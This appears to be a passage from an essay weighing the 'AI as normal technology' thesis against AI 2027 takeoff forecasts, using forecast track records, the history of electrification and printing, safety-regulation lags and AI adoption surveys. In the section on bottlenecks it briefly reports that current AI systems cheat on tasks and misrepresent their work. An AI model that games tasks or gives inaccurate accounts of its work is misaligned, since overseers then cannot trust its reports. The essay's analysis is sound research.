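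The argument that AI will remove its own obstacles has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, general-purpose AI fits easily into existing work because a lawyer can consult it like a paralegal. Lawyers and doctors already consult it. In the ambitious version, superintelligent systems will persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape, learn tacit knowledge from millions of conversations, and help design the robots and factories they need. Alexander concedes that industry presents more barriers than office work.

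Even some writers who expect an intelligence explosion think that superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much. Chan and colleagues say that experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval would still take time.

Proponents of this argument expect competition to overcome the remaining reluctance. A country with a modest lead in military research might use an intelligence explosion to make the lead decisive, and Chan and colleagues worry that its rivals might threaten or attack it first. AI companies are also competing closely. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026 that the leading American company was no more than two months ahead, compared with three to nine months in the *AI 2027* scenario. With a lead that small, any company that stopped for safety tests could quickly fall behind. Competition is a good reason to expect AI companies and armies to hurry, but it applies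 less to a hospital, which has no rival racing to replace its doctors and would be liable for the AI's mistakes.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse work out what such a speed-up would mean for institutions. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. When they wrote, the computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms added a threefold gain, and improvements after initial training added perhaps another threefold. Multiplied together, these gains exceed thirtyfold a year. Once AI contributed about as much research as people did, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever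 has.

To show what this would feel like, they imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

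MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would speed up events but not people. They compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because its rules required 15 days' public notice. AI could draft the paperwork in minutes without shortening that notice period.

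The thought experiment also shows a weakness in the argument. Atomic bombs and moon landings required factories, testing and trained staff as well as ideas. If building, testing and training stay slow, much of the century's progress will not happen within the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields which depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. They also advise governments to start removing the bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI now, which would hardly be necessary if AI could be relied on to remove them itself.

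Uneven acceleration could still be dangerous. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject each recipient. So the slowness of institutions, which reassures Narayanan and Kapoor about the labour market, could make this kind of threat worse.

### Bottlenecks outside the system

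Alexander calls recursive self-improvement the key point of disagreement, and was surprised that "AI as Normal Technology" barely discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their September 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology that they had left it out because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. Their reason is that the main bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system.

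The shortage of chips for experiments is one such bottleneck, and it would apply inside the AI companies. If it stops the loop, Narayanan and Kapoor will be right about the first step of the argument. If it doesn't, they will have to rely on later limits, such as safety testing and organisational change, which do little to restrain a system used only inside the company.

They also wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that they kept finding more unsolved research problems on the way to it. Their claim was more convincing in September 2025 than it is now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. But writing code is only part of research, and Chan and colleagues report that current systems still cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and sometimes need people to step in.

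The original essay predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment. He compares the expected curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Narayanan holds that the normal-technology framework applies unless there is a discontinuity. Alexander's forecast poses a difficulty for that position, because AI could become superhuman within a year or two without one.

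Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, but this concession fits awkwardly with the rest of their guide. If all the important bottlenecks were external, self-improvement would make little difference to whether they were right.

Society may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as AI takes over economic, cultural and political roles. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would instead organise and fight back, and that the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank.

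Jedlička criticises the gradual scenarios, and he notes that *AI 2027* depicts conflict between America and China. His criticism is weaker against a sudden takeoff, which might leave opponents only months to organise, and he does not estimate how quickly opposition could form. But it casts doubt on the assumption that institutions can only lag behind AI. A frightened public might force a government to act well before a legislature would normally have finished its hearings.

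### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* makes predictions that its authors wanted people to check, and they have graded many of them themselves. The table combines the grades Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 with those in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026).

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| By mid-2025, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | The best score was 74.5% |
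| In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and struggle to attract wide use | Broadly correct |
| In June 2025, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| In 2025, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| In early 2026, AI automates much of coding | Very accurate, in the authors' judgement |
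| In mid-2026, China merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power | The authors saw no sign of this |
| By mid-2026, the leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders | Not achieved |

This is a good record for such detailed predictions, though most are running a little late. But the overall score is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on which predictions are counted and how they are averaged. In the first round, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but almost half of those concerned computing power, which they considered less informative. In August the estimate rose to between 70% and 90%. By then they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which the scenario had been too optimistic, and this may explain part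 of the rise.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. It found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later it described many of the scenario's specific predictions as scarily close to reality.

Predictions about society have generally been less accurate than predictions about technology. The August update lists the forecast of public concern about AI as the biggest error, though it adds that the survey chosen to measure that concern may have been a bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", eerily accurate, but say its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This matters because the later parts of the argument, about adoption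 and institutions, are predictions about society. The central prediction, a takeoff in 2027, cannot be checked yet.

### Revised dates

The authors' forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2027 when he started work on the scenario, but his median forecast was 2028 by the time it came out. The dates moved later during 2025. Newspapers reported this as a retreat in January 2026, and their reports contained errors that the authors tried to correct in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

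The forecasts then moved earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland now forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had thought. Another was Kokotajlo's judgement of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him so much that he cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years of work to one.

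By August they had a simpler method, which starts from how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled coding speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the automated coder by only about a year. The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it came largely from surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up.

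Three different methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The authors admit that their existing views may have unconsciously biased their choice of inputs. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August forecast, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. In November the authors again moved their forecasts earlier.

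These dates are at the early end of a wide range. An early 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s for AGI. The latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. But the same researchers did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that many of them, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expected society to take decades to use what AI could already do. The survey is old, though, and RAND warns that rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

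## What the record of earlier technologies shows

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to take decades to adapt to AI because it took decades to adapt to earlier general-purpose technologies. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they assume AI will follow the usual patterns of diffusion unless there is specific evidence that it won't. Their main precedent is the electrification of American factories, as described by an economic historian who was trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

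### Electricity in the factory

By the late 1980s companies had been buying computers for years, yet measured productivity was growing slowly. David (1990) pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that the dynamo, which generates electric power, had also been slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. The gains became obvious in the productivity figures only in the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's station opened.

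The delay had a lot to do with buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned heavy iron shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts. Machines had to stand where a shaft could reach them, so they were often not arranged in the order in which the work was done.

At first, most owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts. Each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines, an arrangement called group drive, and little else in the factory changed. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

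David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturing output grew more than 5% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. For about three decades before that, the difference had been less than 1% a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

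Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. Their old plants still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from power companies did not become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional stations were replacing generators inside individual plants. That shift depended on politics as well as engineering, because regional networks could grow only once power companies were largely free of regulation by individual towns.

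David and Wright give a second cause that had little to do with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then closed it off by law. After 1920, industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. The boom of the 1920s came from both better factories and this new labour market, so the 40-year delay partly reflects the war and the change in immigration law, not just how long organisations take to learn.

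The original returns of the American manufacturing census for this period no longer exist, which has made it hard to measure how electricity affected individual factories and their workers, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). Most of the case therefore rests on comparisons between whole industries. David's *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), a longer version of the argument, warns that the analogy with computers has many limits if taken literally.

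Electrification, Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example of slow diffusion, was fast compared with other energy transitions. Steam engines provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1900. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78%. Devine (1983) calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete transition of its kind in energy use.

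### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first printing press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 there were presses in 205 European cities, about one in nine, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. The press spread this far even though the method of casting metal type was nearly a trade secret, with no known description published until 1540.

Economists have found no effect of printing on national productivity or income. But Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that cities with a press before 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities. His VoxEU summary of the work, *Information technology and economic change*, puts the advantage at 21 percentage points, in a century when the average city grew by 30%.

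Dittmar checked in two ways whether printers had picked cities that were about to boom. First, cities with presses had grown no faster than others in the century before 1500. Second, printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, so cities closer to Mainz were more likely to get an early press, though distance had not predicted growth before printing. Using only the differences in adoption that distance explains, Dittmar still found that presses had a large effect on city growth.

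Ports gained most from printing, probably because printed books taught skills that merchants needed. The first known printed mathematics book, from 1478, taught arithmetic to young men going into trade, and the first published account of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494. This history fits the normal-technology view well, because the economic benefits were real but local and depended on people learning new ways of doing business.

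The political effects were much larger, and a measure of productivity alone would have missed them. Printing was critical to the spread of the Reformation, which split western Christianity and led to more than a century of religious wars. Dittmar notes that German cities with early presses grew slowly during the 1600s, when the Thirty Years' War emptied many prosperous towns. He suggests that printing may have lost some of its economic benefits to the conflict it helped promote.

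The Reformation began nearly 70 years after the first printing press, when Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. Printers had spent those decades setting up presses, so his pamphlets could spread through Germany within a few years. AI can also spread quickly over an existing network, because its developers did not have to build the internet or sell everyone a phone first.

Printing was lightly regulated at first, partly because guild rules did not cover it. In 1515 Pope Leo X banned printing any book without the Church's approval, and in 1521 the Holy Roman Emperor banned Luther's writings. Neither order stopped the printing of banned works. Books were heavy and easily damaged, so a printer in Strasbourg who wanted to sell a Wittenberg pamphlet usually reprinted it locally. This meant that a ban enforced in one city did not stop the presses in another.

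Licensing worked better where one government had power over a few presses. England confined most printing to London and kept a licensing system, with interruptions, until 1695. The contrast suggests that controls on powerful AI would depend more on how many producers and rival governments there are than on how strict the rules are.

### Computers, the internet and shrinking lags

Computers at first followed the same pattern as electricity. Economists could find no productivity gains from them until the mid-1990s, when American productivity growth picked up for about a decade before slowing again. The gains arrived about 20 years after the first personal computers went on sale, or about 40 years after businesses began using mainframes. It is hard to tell whether adaptation to new technologies is getting faster, because there are so few cases and the starting dates depend on which event is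 counted.

There is much more evidence about how long technologies take to reach different countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They often had no record of a technology's arrival, so they inferred the date from how its use later grew. Use rises steeply after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. By this method, steam and motor ships reached the American merchant fleet in 1813, Argentina's in 1868, Japan's in 1901 and Nigeria's in 1959.

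The average lag was 47 years, but it shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the digital era. Comin and Hobijn add that the trend cannot continue forever.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. They found that the lag averaged 41 years but varied enormously.

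| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

They estimate that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival is about two thirds shorter for one invented a century later. This is evidence against treating electricity's 40 years as a fixed rule. But solar power and electric vehicles show that a recent invention can still spread slowly if it has to compete on cost or needs new equipment. The shortest lags are also partly an effect of the data, because a country that will take 30 years to adopt an invention from 2009 cannot appear in the figures yet. The 4G figures count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

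The lag studies mostly measure when a technology arrives in a country, which may be a poor guide to how intensively the country uses it. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies while falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues put the average intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of that in advanced ones, though the gap has narrowed for mobile networks.

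A new chatbot can reach most of the world on the day its developer releases it, so by this measure AI's lag is close to zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about the reorganisation that follows access. The historical evidence on that stage consists of a few case studies, the best of which is on electricity.

### How long safety rules took

Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to argue that ordinary regulation can stop companies from competing by skimping on safety. Their examples include American steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation. In each industry, companies could leave customers or workers to bear the cost of accidents, and they stopped competing this way once regulation shifted that cost to them. Thompson summarises the pattern as an early period of safety chaos before adequate rules are in place.

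The chaos lasted much longer in some industries than in others. The table gives American dates, except for the invention of the car. The starting point is an early, well-documented harm, because nobody can confidently identify the first harm in every industry.

| Technology | First use | Early serious harm | First effective federal rule | Gap between harm and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807, regular service on the Hudson | 1816, a boiler explosion kills people aboard the *Washington* | 1852, inspection of boilers and licensing of engineers | 36 years |
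| Industrial meatpacking | Late 1870s, refrigerated rail cars carry beef from Chicago | 1879, European countries start banning American pork for fear of parasites | 1906, inspection of meat sold across state lines | About 27 years |
| Cars | 1886, Karl Benz patents his car in Germany | 1899, a car kills a pedestrian in New York | 1966, national safety standards for vehicles | 67 years |
| Aeroplanes | 1903, the Wright brothers' first flight | 1908, a passenger dies in a crash | 1926, licensing of pilots and aircraft | 18 years |

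Deciding which regulation counts as "effective" involves some judgement. Congress passed a steamboat law in 1838, but it was too weak to stop the explosions. States and cities set speed limits and licensed drivers in the early 1900s, so the 67 years for cars is the time it took to regulate the safety of the vehicle itself. By the time those rules came, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Aviation had the shortest gap, partly because the industry wanted federal rules to reassure passengers who were afraid to fly.

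Both sides can use this history. The rules worked without a ban on steam engines or aeroplanes, but they came after decades of deaths, which seems a poor standard to aim for. Regulators could learn from accidents because no single accident was too large to recover from. A boiler explosion killed the people near it, and Congress could study what had happened. If an AI system could cause a disaster on the scale that proponents of the superintelligence view fear, regulators might not get a chance to correct the rules afterwards.

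Narayanan and Kapoor also selected their examples to show that regulation can succeed, choosing industries in which it eventually did. These examples are enough to refute the claim that safety races never end, but a government can't use them to estimate how often such races end, or how soon.

Rules can also speed up the adoption of a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the ESIGN Act of 2000, for example, with helping electronic commerce spread. The law made electronic signatures and records legally valid throughout the United States, so a company that had worried whether a court would enforce an online contract no longer needed a paper copy.

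Their other example is small drones. Until 2016, how liability law applied to them was unclear, and businesses generally needed individual exemptions from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly them. The agency then published standard rules, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Some of that growth came from lifting one of the agency's own restrictions, so the case supports removing bad rules as much as writing good ones. Drones were also getting cheaper and better, and online shopping was already growing before 2000. Still, both cases make it plausible that legal uncertainty can hold a technology back, and that a clear rule can help even when it adds obligations.

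### Choosing a comparison

A few precedents can support only a weak forecast. Suppose ten earlier general-purpose technologies all took decades to transform the economy. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of an exception at 1/(n + 2) after n cases without one. With ten cases, the chance that the next technology breaks the pattern is 1 in 12. If only four of the cases are independent, it is 1 in 6. Both figures assume that AI is typical of the group, which is the point in dispute.

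It is also unclear how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Economists have put waterwheels, railways, lasers and even the factory system on their lists. David and Wright worry that the concept may be getting out of hand, and doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Every list also leaves out inventions that people expected to transform the economy but that never did. Fink and colleagues, for example, deliberately study major technologies that became common in both rich and poor countries. Including the failures would make the typical new technology look slower, or less important, than electricity.

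Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe partly because there is no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate. Their use of the history of electricity to forecast the spread of AI is still defensible, because there are dozens of documented cases of technologies spreading and none of an AI catastrophe. But this also means that the cases of technologies spreading are very weak evidence about safety.

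The choice of analogy also tends to determine which policies people favor. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution, and the succession of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. The nuclear comparison leads to audits and export controls, the industrial one to retraining and wage insurance, and the computing one to worries about privacy and a few dominant companies. Makrehchi thinks all three apply at once, and adds that no past transition was a true singularity, a break after which existing institutions could no longer cope. That history is only partly reassuring, because the first such break would have no precedent either.

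Sceptics can also point to a long line of failed forecasts about AI itself. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. In the following decade some pioneers predicted machines that could do anything a person can. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are now a weaker reason to expect little from AI, because the abilities those pioneers overestimated are what has recently advanced fastest.

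The most important difference between AI and its predecessors is that AI may help with its own spread. Thompson observes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. AI can already help with work such as planning a new factory or training its foremen, which a dynamo couldn't do. The difference is partly one of degree, because earlier technologies also helped people learn to use them. Printers sold the textbooks that taught merchants to use printed tables, and people learn to use new software from the internet.

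Such help would have addressed only some causes of the delay in electrifying factories. Owners and engineers had to discover the single-storey layout by experiment, and good advice might have saved them years. It would have done much less to lower the price of electricity, and nothing to make a sound old factory worth scrapping. AI is easier to start using, because a firm can try a language model without replacing its buildings, so it seems reasonable to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. How much faster depends on how many of the remaining obstacles are problems of knowledge, which AI could help solve, and how many are matters of law, liability or cost.

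### Productivity and national power

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument about diffusion to competition between countries, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a country gains lasting power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States made wider use of computers and kept its lead. Ding attributes such differences largely to education, especially the training of many ordinary engineers.

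If Ding is right, a government should worry less about whether its best AI model is a few months ahead and more about whether its hospitals, factories and small firms can use AI at all. This would weaken the rationale for the race in *AI 2027*, where America and China compete to have the leading model. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the newsletter writer dkalish reports on a May 2025 debate between Lifland and Kapoor and finds Ding's case convincing. But dkalish suspects that a focus on diffusion at home overlooks international rivalry and espionage against AI companies.

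Military history supports that suspicion. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight and before any airline ran a scheduled aeroplane service. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in August 1945, about a decade before nuclear power stations supplied much electricity. In both cases, one determined government with a large budget was enough to put the technology to military use before it spread through the economy.

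Ding's theory is about which countries rise over several decades, so these cases do not refute it. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years, and its longer dominance owed much more to its economy, but four years is a long time in a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and their historical evidence is weakest there, because some of the technologies that changed the economy slowly also brought some of the fastest military changes on record.

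## Surveys, usage data and economic statistics

Both sides also cite figures on how fast people are adopting AI, often the same ones. The most disputed come from an August 2024 survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 39.4% of them used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. But most people used it lightly, and the economists estimated that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

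In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat the second figure as the important one. Bick and colleagues had used it to estimate that American labour productivity rises by between 0.125% and 0.875% if AI makes each assisted task 25% more productive, the median result of five randomised studies. In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander says that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He is right that a short exchange can matter a lot if the user is powerful. But a tool that assists 3% of working hours has no direct effect on the other 97%, so hours matter to a forecast about the whole economy.

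### The same survey two years on

Bick and his co-authors have kept running the survey and have revised their old figures. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, now puts the share of adults using generative AI at 44.6% for August 2024 and 61.8% for May 2026. Comparing the May 2026 figure with the original 39.4% overstates the growth by about five percentage points.

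Estimates of the share of working hours assisted by generative AI have risen too. The final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, gives a range of 1% to 7% for late 2024, double the range Narayanan and Kapoor quoted. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, this share grew from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the two years to mid-2026.

Those two numbers can support very different forecasts. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, AI will assist half of all working hours in about 35 years, but if it keeps rising by the same proportion, that will take about eight. Two years of data aren't enough to tell which assumption is better.

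The survey also asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Their answers imply that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in 2024. Dividing the hours saved by the hours assisted gives about 21 minutes saved per hour of use, slightly less than the 23 minutes in 2024, even though models had improved greatly. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better models do not quickly lead to better work.

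However, the survey is bad at measuring the aggressive adopters who matter most to Alexander. Its highest answer is "more than 4 additional hours", according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, so someone who saved five hours in a week looks the same as someone who saved thirty. Time spent using AI is also becoming a worse guide to how much work AI does. A programmer who gives an agent a task and goes to lunch might report two minutes of use for several hours' worth of work.

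### The comparison with personal computers

Bick and colleagues modelled their main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", on a question about computers in a 1984 government survey. This let them compare the two technologies at a similar age. In the February 2025 revision of their paper, they found that 27% of workers used generative AI about two years after the release of ChatGPT, while 25% had used a computer at work three years after the release of the IBM PC. Outside work the figures were 34% and 5%.

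Almost all of AI's lead in that version therefore came from use outside work, where cost made a large difference. A home computer was expensive in 1984, while ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a computer or phone. In the final version's revised figures, AI also spread faster at work.

The result also depends on the starting dates, which the economists chose partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology had its first mass-market product. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make the spread of computers look even slower.

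Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly that the comparison ignores how much people used each technology. A secretary who typed at a computer all day in 1984 and a manager who asks a chatbot one question a month both count as users. They write that AI adoption may have been much slower than PC adoption, depending on the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that the comparison is good evidence that people start using AI quickly, but it can't show how quickly users' work changes.

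### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of AI adoption in the US at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, while Bick and colleagues found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives estimated that 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI.

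The share of firms that use AI can differ widely from the share of workers employed by those firms, because most firms are small but most people work for large ones. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms and employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% by the first measure and 56% by the second.

The wording of the question matters nearly as much. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag notes that use under that definition rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", which includes simple tasks such as drafting emails. The rate was about 18% by the end of the year, and most of that increase came from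 the new question.

The newer series has since risen more gradually. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Fortune reported that about a quarter were using it by December 2026, slightly more than had expected to.

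The table adds recent figures from OpenAI's count of its users, Gallup's survey of American employees, and a survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey.

| Source and date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People worldwide who use its products each week | 1.2 billion |
| FRED, second quarter of 2026 | American adults under 65 who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% |
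| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | American employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | American businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | About 25% |
| The FRED Blog, second quarter of 2026 | American working hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% |
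| McKinsey, August 2026 | Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

Surveys can show high AI adoption even when the average effect is small, because most of them put occasional and heavy users in the same category. An accountant at a large company might use a chatbot every few months to reword an email, while a colleague uses it for half of every day. The accountant counts as a user in Gallup's survey and her employer counts as an adopter in the Atlanta survey, even though her use saves almost no time and has no effect on the company's profit.

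McKinsey's figure is probably the closest of these to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by diffusion, and it did not rise from the previous survey. But "any effect" could be tiny, and a company might gain a lot from AI without being able to trace the gain to it. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 2,473 small businesses, of which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the owners had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on AI than most small-business owners.

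It is also easy to mistake a temporary pause in adoption for a lasting limit. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* described adoption as stagnating in late 2025, when one survey found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work had fallen from 46% to 37% in three months. Bick and colleagues found that daily use at work had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults in a year. Use has since grown again. Gallup found that 8% of employees used AI daily in mid-2025 and, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), 13% in February 2026. The latest figure is 16%, double the share little more than a year earlier.

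### Doctors

Alexander says 76% of doctors use AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor put the figure at about 12%. Both could be right, because they count different uses. Alexander's figure covers doctors who had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which could include choosing a drug or planning treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, from the American Medical Association, covers only those who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

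Alexander reports the 76% figure without the survey's wording or sample size, so it is hard to tell whether the typical respondent used ChatGPT every day or had only tried it twice. Some of Alexander's colleagues may have a chatbot check their treatment plans every day, and a doctor who does this could truthfully say they had never asked one for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

The 12% is more useful as a measure of change because it can be compared with the previous year's figure. It rose by one percentage point, which is slow. But both surveys date from about 2024, before the current generation of models, so they are poor guides to what doctors do now.

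The two sides disagree less about the practice itself. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call second opinions a well-founded use, because even unreliable AI can help catch errors. They object to treating such figures as proof that doctors are handing decisions over to AI, which neither survey measured.

### A hundred million users

A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison is unfair. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew about as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads later proved somewhat disappointing. Two months is also too short for people to reorganise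 their work around a new product.

They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, which the chart leaves out. They were right to warn against extrapolating from the first two months, but the slowdown did not last. OpenAI reported over 300 million weekly users in December 2024, and by September 2026 it had four times as many. The chart also doesn't show what people do with ChatGPT.

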